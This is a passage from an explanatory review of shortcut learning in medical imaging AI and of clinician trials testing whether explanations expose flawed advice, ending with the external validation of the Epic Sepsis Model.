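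The problem also existed within a single hospital. A network classified portable X-rays at Mount Sinai as coming from a ward or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later learned that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

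Some of the same researchers then studied hip fractures at Mount Sinai. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* describes a network that was trained on 17,587 hip X-rays and detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The researchers suspected that it relied on the patient's characteristics and how the hospital had handled the case. To test this, they built new test sets that paired each X-ray showing a fracture with one showing no fracture from a similar patient. If the network could recognize fractures, it should still have been able to tell the two apart.

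Matching patients on age and sex made little difference (AUROC 0.76). Matching them also on body mass index, pain and recent falls reduced the AUROC to 0.67. When the researchers added the scanner, the department and other details of the hospital's process, it fell to 0.52, which is roughly chance. A developer who matched only on age and sex would have concluded that the network was fine, and the large public collections rarely include the other variables. The researchers found the problem without using heat maps or any other explanation of the network.

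A hip fracture network from Adelaide passed the same test, with an AUROC of 0.99 before and after matching. That network first located the hip joint and then examined it in much finer detail. But the test was also easier, because the Australian data had weaker links between fractures and care, and fewer variables to match on. Although the network passed, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that it worked less well on subtle fractures, detecting 90.0% of them compared with 98.1% of all fractures.

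Some of these cues are medically reasonable, since older people who have fallen break their hips more often. But a radiologist already knows the patient's age and whether she fell, so if he treats the network's score as independent evidence from the image, he counts the same facts twice. The hip researchers simulated this by combining the score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that had learned from both together. The loss is small, but the radiologist could not tell how much of the score was new information.

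### Why a heat map doesn't show the scanner

A scanner's effect on an image is hard to see on a saliency map because it is spread across the whole image, through slight differences in contrast, sharpness, noise or file compression. The blurred backgrounds that Adebayo and colleagues tested were hard to see for the same reason. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

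Suppose the scanner's texture adds 0.1 to the log odds of disease in each of the 49 regions, and a metal token in one corner adds another 0.5. The scanner contributes 4.9 in total, almost ten times as much as the token. But on the map, the corner has a value of 0.6 and every other region has 0.1, so the corner is six times as bright as any other region and the scanner's effect looks like an empty background.

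In the maps Zech and colleagues produced, so many regions helped identify the correct hospital that the token didn't stand out. They subtracted the average from each map to make the token visible, which removed the evenly spread part of the signal from the map.

A map can also highlight a medically plausible region even when the network relies on a shortcut. For example, if a network relies on image sharpness, and sharpness is easiest to measure where the lungs meet the ribs, the map will highlight the lungs, which would reassure a radiologist.

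For such signals, testing the data can be easier than explaining the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these "detectives" can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without it, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. A negative result rules out only the cues that the detectives were built to detect.

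### Surgical ink and melanoma

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) demonstrated a shortcut in a neural network that had European approval as a medical device for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers photographed 130 moles and other pigmented lesions (107 benign, 23 melanomas). They photographed them again after marking the skin with gentian violet, a surgical ink, and then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures.

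| Images | Melanomas detected | Benign lesions correctly cleared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

When the ink was present, false alarms rose from 17 to 58 of the 107 benign lesions. The ink raised the scores of many benign lesions above the threshold, but most benign lesions still scored lower than the melanomas. The AUROC therefore fell by less than 0.05, and someone who looked only at that figure could have missed the problem.

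Since each lesion served as its own comparison, the ink is the obvious cause. Surgeons mark skin before they operate, so ink in a training image may have been a sign that a doctor was already worried about the lesion, which would make it a care-process signal. The researchers raise the possibility that markings were especially common in the melanoma training images.

Heat maps in this study indicated that the ink caused the false alarms. That agrees with the photographs, but the researchers had designed the whole study around ink before they made any maps. The cropped images produced only 3 false alarms, compared with 17 from skin that had never been marked, a difference nobody seems to have predicted. Either something else in the surrounding skin had also been causing false alarms, or the network worked better when the lesion filled the picture.

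### COVID-19 and the marks on the film

In 2020 many groups reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated whether the networks were detecting the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, research groups tended to publish instructions for building their models and not the models themselves, so DeGrave and colleagues built several hundred versions of their own.

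The training data was also assembled in the usual way. The 408 images of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific articles and websites, and the images of patients without it came from ChestX-ray14. Any difference between the two sources, medical or not, therefore perfectly separated patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

The first evidence of a problem came from an external test, in which the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images did just as poorly on the original dataset, even though the sick and healthy patients in the Spanish data came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues checked for causes other than shortcuts. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excessive complexity was not the cause. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a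 radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

They used saliency maps to find out what the networks relied on. Their method, Expected Gradients, is a version of integrated gradients that compares the image with many baseline images instead of one. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the image, or its edges. The maps also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to appear higher in the COVID-19 images.

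DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suspicions by editing images. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised its log odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual images and may not be typical, but a marker should not affect the prediction.

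The saliency maps were useful because they suggested specific cues for the researchers to check, whereas the external test showed only that something was wrong. Those checks were essential because maps can highlight a tag even when the network does not use it, as Adebayo and colleagues found.

The maps also helped with a weakness of external tests, which a network can pass by using a shortcut that works at both the old and the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) about as well at new hospitals as at old ones. Either could be such a shortcut if it is related to COVID-19 in both places. They concluded that less than half of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease, and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

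That recommendation goes beyond what the audit showed. DeGrave and colleagues read the maps after the external test had led them to expect a shortcut, and they knew which parts of an X-ray radiologists normally examine for COVID-19. The study did not test whether a reader unaware of the external results would have rejected the networks.

### Generating counterfactual images

The COVID-19 audit also used generated images, which can show cues that a heat map can't. A counterfactual image is an altered version of a real one, designed to show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. DeGrave and colleagues produced theirs with a CycleGAN, a set of neural networks that train against each other:

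1. One network alters X-rays of patients without COVID-19, trying to make them look like X-rays from the COVID-19 collection.
2. Another network tries to tell the altered images from real COVID-19 images, which forces the first to imitate whatever distinguishes the collection.
3. A third network converts the altered images back. Training penalises any difference from the original, so the first network has an incentive to leave the rest of the image alone.

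A fourth network checks the images converted in the opposite direction. A person can then compare each X-ray with its altered version. The CycleGAN made the lungs cloudier, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19. It also added or removed left-right markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. When the researchers gave the altered images to the COVID-19 networks, their predictions reliably switched.

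The switch shows that the networks depended on something the CycleGAN had changed, but not which change mattered, because the CycleGAN made several at once. The CycleGAN also learned from the two image collections, not from the audited networks, so its images could in principle show a difference that those networks ignored.

In the later dermatology audit, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues studied five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. They generated pairs of similar images that received different predictions, and asked dermatologists to describe how the images in each pair differed. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the classifiers included ones used by academics and ones sold to consumers.

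The dermatologists found that the classifiers relied partly on features dermatologists would use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A person looking at a pair of images can see that one is pinker than the other, whereas a heat map would not have revealed the reliance on colour balance.

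This audit is the best example of a suspicion that began with an explanation. It required a generator, a careful comparison of many images and several specialists, which is far more than a heat map beside a prediction on a doctor's screen. Generators have since improved. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study of counterfactual images of the retina, eye specialists could hardly tell generated images from real ones. Realistic images make differences easier to describe, but a realistic change may not affect the classifier's output, so auditors have to edit one feature at a time to find out whether it does.

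### What first exposed each shortcut

| Audit | Shortcut | Size of the effect | First exposed by | Contribution of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Chest drains | AUROC 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without | A radiologist reviewing images and errors | None reported |
| Zech and colleagues | Hospital and department | AUROC 0.931 at the original hospitals, 0.815 elsewhere | External test | Identified the metal token as one cue |
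| *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* | Patient traits, scanner and care | AUROC 0.78, falling to 0.52 with matched patients | Prior suspicion and a matched test set | None reported |
| *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* | Surgical ink | 17 false alarms without ink, 58 with it | Prior suspicion and paired photographs | Supported the finding |
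| DeGrave and colleagues (COVID-19) | Markers and patient position | Half of performance lost at new hospitals | External test | Suggested the cues that editing confirmed |
| DeGrave and colleagues (dermatology) | Skin texture and colour balance | Not a before-and-after comparison | Generated images read by dermatologists | Produced the finding |

In five of the six cases, people had another reason to suspect a shortcut before they consulted an explanation. Explanations might still have revealed some of these shortcuts. A saliency map might well have highlighted the chest drains if anyone had made one, though it probably wouldn't have highlighted the scanners in the hip fracture study.

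The six audits are also less independent than they appear in the table. Three of them used the NIH images. Zech and Oakden-Rayner co-authored the hip fracture study, and the chest drain audit used a network that Zech had trained. The two audits that made most use of explanations came from the same laboratory, which specialises in explanation methods. Researchers with other habits might have found the same shortcuts in a different order.

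### Newer models and the shortcuts nobody has reported

Recent work has extended these methods to vision-language models, which can answer questions about an image in words. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose models and medical ones such as MedGemma, and found that good average accuracy can hide failure on particular diagnoses. The researchers gave every demographic group the same mix of diagnoses, so that differences in performance between groups could not simply reflect differences in disease. They also repeated their main result on pneumothorax images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung, because some of the positive labels in ChestX-ray14 belong to images taken after treatment, a problem Oakden-Rayner described in 2017.

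Researchers can break results down only by attributes that somebody recorded, such as diagnosis or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that such breakdowns miss failures caused by properties of the image signal itself. It also argues that grouping images by a network's internal features is unlikely to find these failures, because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation. The hip fracture study is a partial counterexample. When its researchers grouped X-rays by the features of a network trained on everyday photographs, the scanner was the largest source of variation. A network trained to find fractures might have discarded more of the information about the scanner, unless the scanner helped it predict them.

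Other researchers try to remove the cues before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that checks large collections of X-rays for problems such as unusual positioning or text on the image, and selects some X-rays for a person to review.

These audits do not show how common shortcuts are, because researchers choose models they have reason to distrust and an audit that finds nothing is harder to publish. Negative results, such as those for the Adelaide hip fracture network and the three COVID-19 collections without sharpness or contrast cues, are too few to estimate a rate. Most of the audited models were research models that no hospital used. The melanoma device and the consumer dermatology classifiers are exceptions, but researchers tested them on collected images without following any patients.

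The same selection affects the comparison between methods, because a shortcut is published only if some method exposes it. Most of these auditors used external tests, matched patients or their own knowledge of the images. All of those methods, and saliency maps too, could miss a cue that is present at every hospital, missing from the records and spread evenly across the image.

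## Experiments with clinicians who are shown explanations of flawed advice

The researchers who audited imaging models were looking for shortcuts and had time to follow up anything odd. A doctor using one of these models is trying to diagnose a patient, and the explanation is one more thing on her screen. Regulators have nevertheless counted on clinicians to notice when a model's reasoning is bad.

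Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomized experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023.

### A pneumonia model that really predicted age

Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 clinicians who treat hospital patients in 13 US states, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In a web survey, the clinicians read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians made three judgements per vignette, deciding separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) were causes, because a patient could have more than one.

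According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the clinicians first saw two vignettes without AI, to measure their accuracy on their own. They then saw six with AI predictions, followed by one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six used a standard model and three used a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

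The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the biased cases. The team trained a model to predict a patient's age from the X-ray, but told clinicians that its output was the likelihood of pneumonia. Patients aged 80 or over therefore got a high score whatever the state of their lungs. The heat map highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and spine, because bone density helps predict age. The patient in the example did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

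Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these maps obvious, since the model was using only areas unrelated to the disease. The researchers had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

On their own, clinicians made 73.0% of the judgements correctly. The table shows how much the AI predictions changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

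| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians got 73 of every 100 judgements right without help, about 62 with biased advice, and about 64 with biased advice and a heat map. Most of the loss without heat maps was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. One would expect this from a model that rates pneumonia as likely in everyone over 80.

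### How large a benefit could the trial have missed?

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have made things slightly worse or recovered almost two thirds of the loss. The trial rules out a full recovery by a wide margin, but it can't rule out a useful partial one. Jabbour's remark that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" is fair, but the result doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

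Heat maps were associated with a gain of 1.5 points when the advice came from the standard model and 2.3 points when it came from the biased one. If clinicians had been using the maps to catch bad advice, the gain should have been much larger with the biased model. Neither estimate is precise, but the two are close enough to suggest that clinicians rarely caught bad advice this way.

Vignettes let the researchers give clinicians wrong advice without endangering anyone, and compare every answer with a known diagnosis. But someone filling in a web survey can't examine the patient again or order another test, and a wrong answer has no consequences for the patient. Doctors on a ward have more information, though they are also interrupted more often. The participants were also younger than clinicians in general, with a median age of 34. For these reasons, the loss of 11.3 points is a poor estimate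 of a biased model's effect in a hospital. The comparison between the two randomized groups is more trustworthy because both worked under the same conditions.

The survey was also short, and each clinician saw only three biased predictions, too few to discover that the model always predicted pneumonia in very old patients. A clinician who used the model for months might notice this pattern, with or without heat maps. But half of the AI vignettes used a biased model, and a flaw that appears so often should be easier to notice than one that affects an occasional patient.

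Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Telling them might not have helped much. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people who knew about possible false signals still did not reject the flawed model when they saw heat maps.

Jabbour and colleagues also chose a flaw that should have looked absurd, since no doctor thinks that collarbones show pneumonia. Treatment-induced signals are often much harder to notice. If clinicians miss that a pneumonia model relies on bones, they are unlikely to do better when a faithful explanation shows cancer raising the predicted risk of death somewhat less than it should.

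### How explanations can raise accuracy without exposing errors

Other experiments have found that explanations make clinicians more accurate. These findings do not necessarily conflict with the Michigan result, because most of the experiments used models that were usually right. With such models, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making clinicians more willing to agree.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives correct advice in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, doctors reach the right diagnosis in 68 of those 80 cases and in 10 of the other 20, for a total of 78. With explanations, they trust the model more and get 74 of the 80 right but only 8 of the 20, for a total of 82. Their overall accuracy improves by four points, although they catch fewer of the model's errors. At a hospital where the model was right only half the time, the same doctors would get about 66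 of 100 cases right with explanations and 68 without.

To find out whether explanations help people detect errors, researchers have to report results for wrong advice separately. Systematically wrong advice makes an even better test, because a model that relies on a shortcut repeats the same mistake for the same kind of patient.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) has the most encouraging result on accuracy. In the study, 76 dermatologists each tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. They first saw only the classifier's diagnosis. In a second phase, they saw the same images with an explanation that named a feature dermatologists themselves use and marked where it was. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013), or about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.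 Performance improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and did not change for 22.

Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the gain could have come from looking at the same images again. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because other studies have found that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a fixed order is still a weaker design than random assignment.

The researchers planted no errors in this study, so any wrong advice came from the classifier's own mistakes. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the collection that supplied the images, which was higher than the dermatologists' accuracy. They could improve by deferring to it more often, and to some extent they did. In 753 readings with eye-tracking data, they disagreed with the classifier 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. When the classifier was wrong, the eye-tracking analysis found no significant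 difference between the phases with and without explanations, so there was no sign that explanations made dermatologists look harder at its mistakes.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*). Predictions alone raised the average accuracy of 116 clinicians from 66.2% to 72.3%. With explanations as well, it was 73.2% (P = 0.34).

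The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. Their overall agreement with the classifier rose slightly, from 77.1% to 79.5%. Agreement when the classifier was wrong matters most for safety, and it rose from 63% to 67.9%, but this increase was not statistically significant and the interval includes a small fall.

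The group suggests that its second experiment succeeded because the classifier was better, participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and the screen showed only the explanation that the classifier was most confident about. The earlier version also showed low-confidence explanations, which may have confused people. Hiding them makes the screen easier to read, but a doctor might have taken several weak explanations as a warning that the classifier was guessing.

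Explanations barely improved neurosurgeons' accuracy in a study described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). The 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with AI predictions, and then with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% changed for the worse. The review mentions no deliberately wrong predictions in this study, so the results show whether the maps improve ordinary diagnosis but provide little evidence about whether they expose a systematic flaw.

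### Written explanations from language models

Language models can give their reasons in sentences, which a doctor can check against what she knows. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to one of the formats or to no advice. Every radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

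The simplest format gave a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The second gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The third gave a chain of thought, a step-by-step argument that ended in one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct any of GPT-4's mistakes.

| Format | GPT-4's first choice correct | Radiologists' gain over no advice (percentage points) | Followed a correct diagnosis with a sound explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation |
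|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 (not significant) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought did best, beating the diagnosis-only group by 7.2 points (P = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when the chain of thought is compared with the ranked list, because radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with a chain of thought as with almost no explanation.

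Part of the chain of thought's advantage over the bare diagnosis probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it right on one more case out of 20. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with the chain of thought and 95.8% with the ranked list, and the chain of thought no longer had a significant effect. The researchers note that this comparison also drops the cases where the format could have mattered most.

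These figures come from very few errors. GPT-4 was wrong on four cases when it gave a chain of thought and on five when it gave only a diagnosis, and these were not all the same cases. Doctors followed wrong advice from the ranked list 80% of the time, which is alarming but could partly reflect especially misleading cases. The errors were also GPT-4's own, scattered over different diseases. An experiment like this can measure how doctors respond to an occasional mistake, but not whether they would recognise a model that repeatedly underestimates the risk of one group of patients.

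Some trials of language-model advice vary only the advice or the warnings that come with it. A 2025 trial gave deliberately wrong suggestions to 44 physicians who had been trained in AI, and a 2026 trial tested warning cues on 72 physicians. Such trials can show how much bad advice misleads doctors or whether a warning protects them, but not whether an explanation would, because they don't compare the same advice with and without an explanation.

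### Where the reviewed studies agree

Ud Din and colleagues searched for every study up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They found 51 studies, with a median of ten clinicians, and rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of 34.

The second of these figures makes explanations look more helpful than it should. The review lists the neurosurgery study as a positive result because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those 6 points came from the AI predictions, before anyone had seen a saliency map. A tally that combines the benefit of advice with the benefit of explaining it can't show how often explanations help.

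Only six of the 51 studies directly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose or by separating the results for right and wrong advice. Their results were much less favourable:

- Two had positive results. Both used explanations designed to make clinicians compare alternatives.
- One found that saliency maps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists.
- One, with six clinicians, found that explanations raised confidence in incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.
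- Two had negative results. In one, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had included deliberately misclassified cases. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the system gave them more detailed explanations.

Trust rose in most of the studies that measured it, but safety improved in only two of the six that tested it, so a rise in trust is not evidence of safety. The six studies are too small and too different in design to establish how often explanations cause harm.

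Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, which they left out of their main count because its designers had drawn the explanations by hand. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions. This agrees with the Michigan trial, and a faulty explanation algorithm is unlikely to explain the result because people had made the explanations.

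AI advice does not always influence clinicians. In one study in the review, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heat maps during their normal work on COVID-19 X-rays. They did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. Doctors who ignore a model can't be misled by its shortcuts, but they also get no benefit from the model or its explanations.

### Why clinicians miss a flaw that is on the screen

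One possibility is that clinicians misread the map. The 2024 dermatology paper by Chanda and colleagues describes how this can happen even to a careful reader. The map highlights the lower left of a mole, and the dermatologist finds a real sign of melanoma there. She then assumes from her own expertise that the classifier used the same sign, when it might have used a ruler or an ink mark in the same area.

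The bones highlighted in the Michigan maps made this harder, but a clinician could still have decided that the map was imprecise, or that the model had detected something she couldn't see. Doctors may also overestimate how well they understand such displays. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often thought they understood an AI system's output better than they did.

If misreading is the main problem, written explanations should work better than coloured images, because a sentence such as "this score is high because the patient is over 80" would be hard to misread. Healthcare Dive reports that Jabbour and colleagues suggested images might be a poor way to describe what a model is doing and that text might be more helpful.

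Another danger is that readers may take a clear, plausible explanation as evidence that the answer is correct. In the radiology experiment, people who saw a chain of thought followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94.0% when it was faulty. If they had been checking the steps, the faulty reasoning should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. The evidence is mixed, though, because with the other two explanation formats, agreement was 9 to 13 percentage points lower when the explanation was faulty. Cases with faulty explanations may also have been harder.

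Some developers deliberately make explanations more plausible. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the ten most important reasons. Their explanation method scores single inputs and pairs of inputs. It chooses the scores by minimising a sum, which in simplified form is:

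mismatch with the dosing model + Σ λₖ × violation of medical rule k

The first part rewards explanations that match the model. The second penalises explanations that break rules taken from guidelines and expert opinion, and each λ sets the weight of one rule. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and the team adjusted the rules until the specialists agreed that the output fitted medical common sense.

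The two parts agree when the dosing model follows the rules but conflict when it has learned something strange. In that case, a large enough λ makes the explanation follow the rules instead of the model. If the model lowers the dose for some patients when their blood sugar rises, a rule against such explanations could remove the odd reason from the list without changing the dose, and the doctor would see sensible reasons for a dangerous recommendation.

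He and colleagues report that their system made junior clinicians significantly more accurate at choosing doses and made little difference for senior ones. Both groups became more confident. These are advantages if the doses are good. But a method that removes "unreasonable" explanations is badly suited to finding unreasonable models, because an unreasonable explanation may be the only visible sign that something is wrong with the model.

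Automation bias is a third possible cause, and it doesn't depend on what the explanation contains. In the Michigan trial, accuracy fell by 11.3 points among clinicians who saw no heat maps, so the prediction alone led them to get diagnoses wrong that they would otherwise have made correctly. An explanation can counteract this bias only if clinicians consult it when the advice is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to saliency maps when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

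Showing clinicians that a model is uncertain may not be enough to lower their trust in it. In the 2024 dermatology study, clinicians could see whether the classifier was confident, but their average trust score was 6.95 when it was and 6.96 when it wasn't.

The ranked list in the radiology experiment may also have encouraged automation bias in a different way. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors choose from it without considering others. A single chain of thought gives only one answer, so doctors are freer to think of another if the argument seems weak.

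These mechanisms call for different remedies, but researchers can't tell them apart from diagnoses alone. A clinician who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in the 80-year-old may have misunderstood the map, found an excuse for it or never looked at it. Researchers could narrow this down by asking participants to write down what the model was relying on before they made a diagnosis. If a participant wrote "the bones" and still followed the advice, that would suggest they had understood the map but found an excuse for it.

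The two safety studies in the review with positive results tried to change how clinicians use the advice. One showed ten clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and reported that accuracy improved and that clinicians judged better when to trust the advice. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think these designs worked because clinicians had to weigh alternatives for themselves.

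Both studies were small, and their approach might also fail to expose a misleading correlation that results from treatment. For example, a system might support its advice to send an asthmatic patient home by showing similar patients from the hospital's records. Most of those patients would have survived, and the doctor would need to know that they had received intensive care to see why the comparison was misleading.

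## Evidence from deployed systems and what is known about harm to patients

In most of the experiments with clinicians, a wrong answer could not hurt a patient, but hospitals have used prediction models on real patients for years. One of the most closely studied is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

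Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment improves survival, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases. A sepsis model therefore helps only if it correctly identifies cases before staff do.

### Inputs that record what a doctor suspects

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe the first version as a logistic regression trained with a penalty that discourages large weights. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital set it to alert at scores of 6 or more, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

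Kamran and colleagues count four kinds of order as signs that a doctor may already suspect sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which checks for bacteria in the blood) and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. Antibiotics were an input to the first version of the model, so a doctor's decision to treat a patient for an infection could raise her score.

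The outcome that Epic trained the model to predict had a similar problem. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis and had little opportunity to learn about cases they missed.

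Removing antibiotics from the inputs might not solve this, because care-process signals are common in hospital records. In the Boston data that Agniel and colleagues studied, about two thirds of the tests that helped predict survival did so better through their timing than through their results.

People can read a logistic regression, and someone who saw this model's inputs might well have questioned the use of antibiotics as one of them. But the weight on antibiotics would probably have looked right, because patients who take them are more likely to have a serious infection, so a doctor would expect antibiotics to raise the score. The weight would not show that the information usually arrives too late to be useful.

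### An outside test in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have to evaluate eight patients to find one case. If they re-evaluated patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity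 of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Any benefit from the Epic Sepsis Model would have gone mostly to the 183 patients with sepsis whom it flagged and who had not received antibiotics promptly. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports Epic's reply that staff might otherwise have missed these patients. The alerts would have helped them if they had led to earlier treatment. But the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays in total, so staff would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183.

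Epic also objected that the hospital's low threshold was bound to produce false alarms. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but it doesn't explain the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed even more cases.

### How the cut-off changes what is measured

The Michigan test counted predictions up to when a patient met the definition of sepsis. Doctors often act before then, so Kamran and colleagues repeated the test with an earlier cut-off on 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays. In 84.8% of those cases, a doctor had placed at least one of the four kinds of order before the patient met the definition.

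Suppose a patient's score is 4 when she arrives. At 10:00 her doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture, and at 10:20 her score rises to 9. She meets the definition of sepsis at 10:45. By noon she is on antibiotics and her score is 25.

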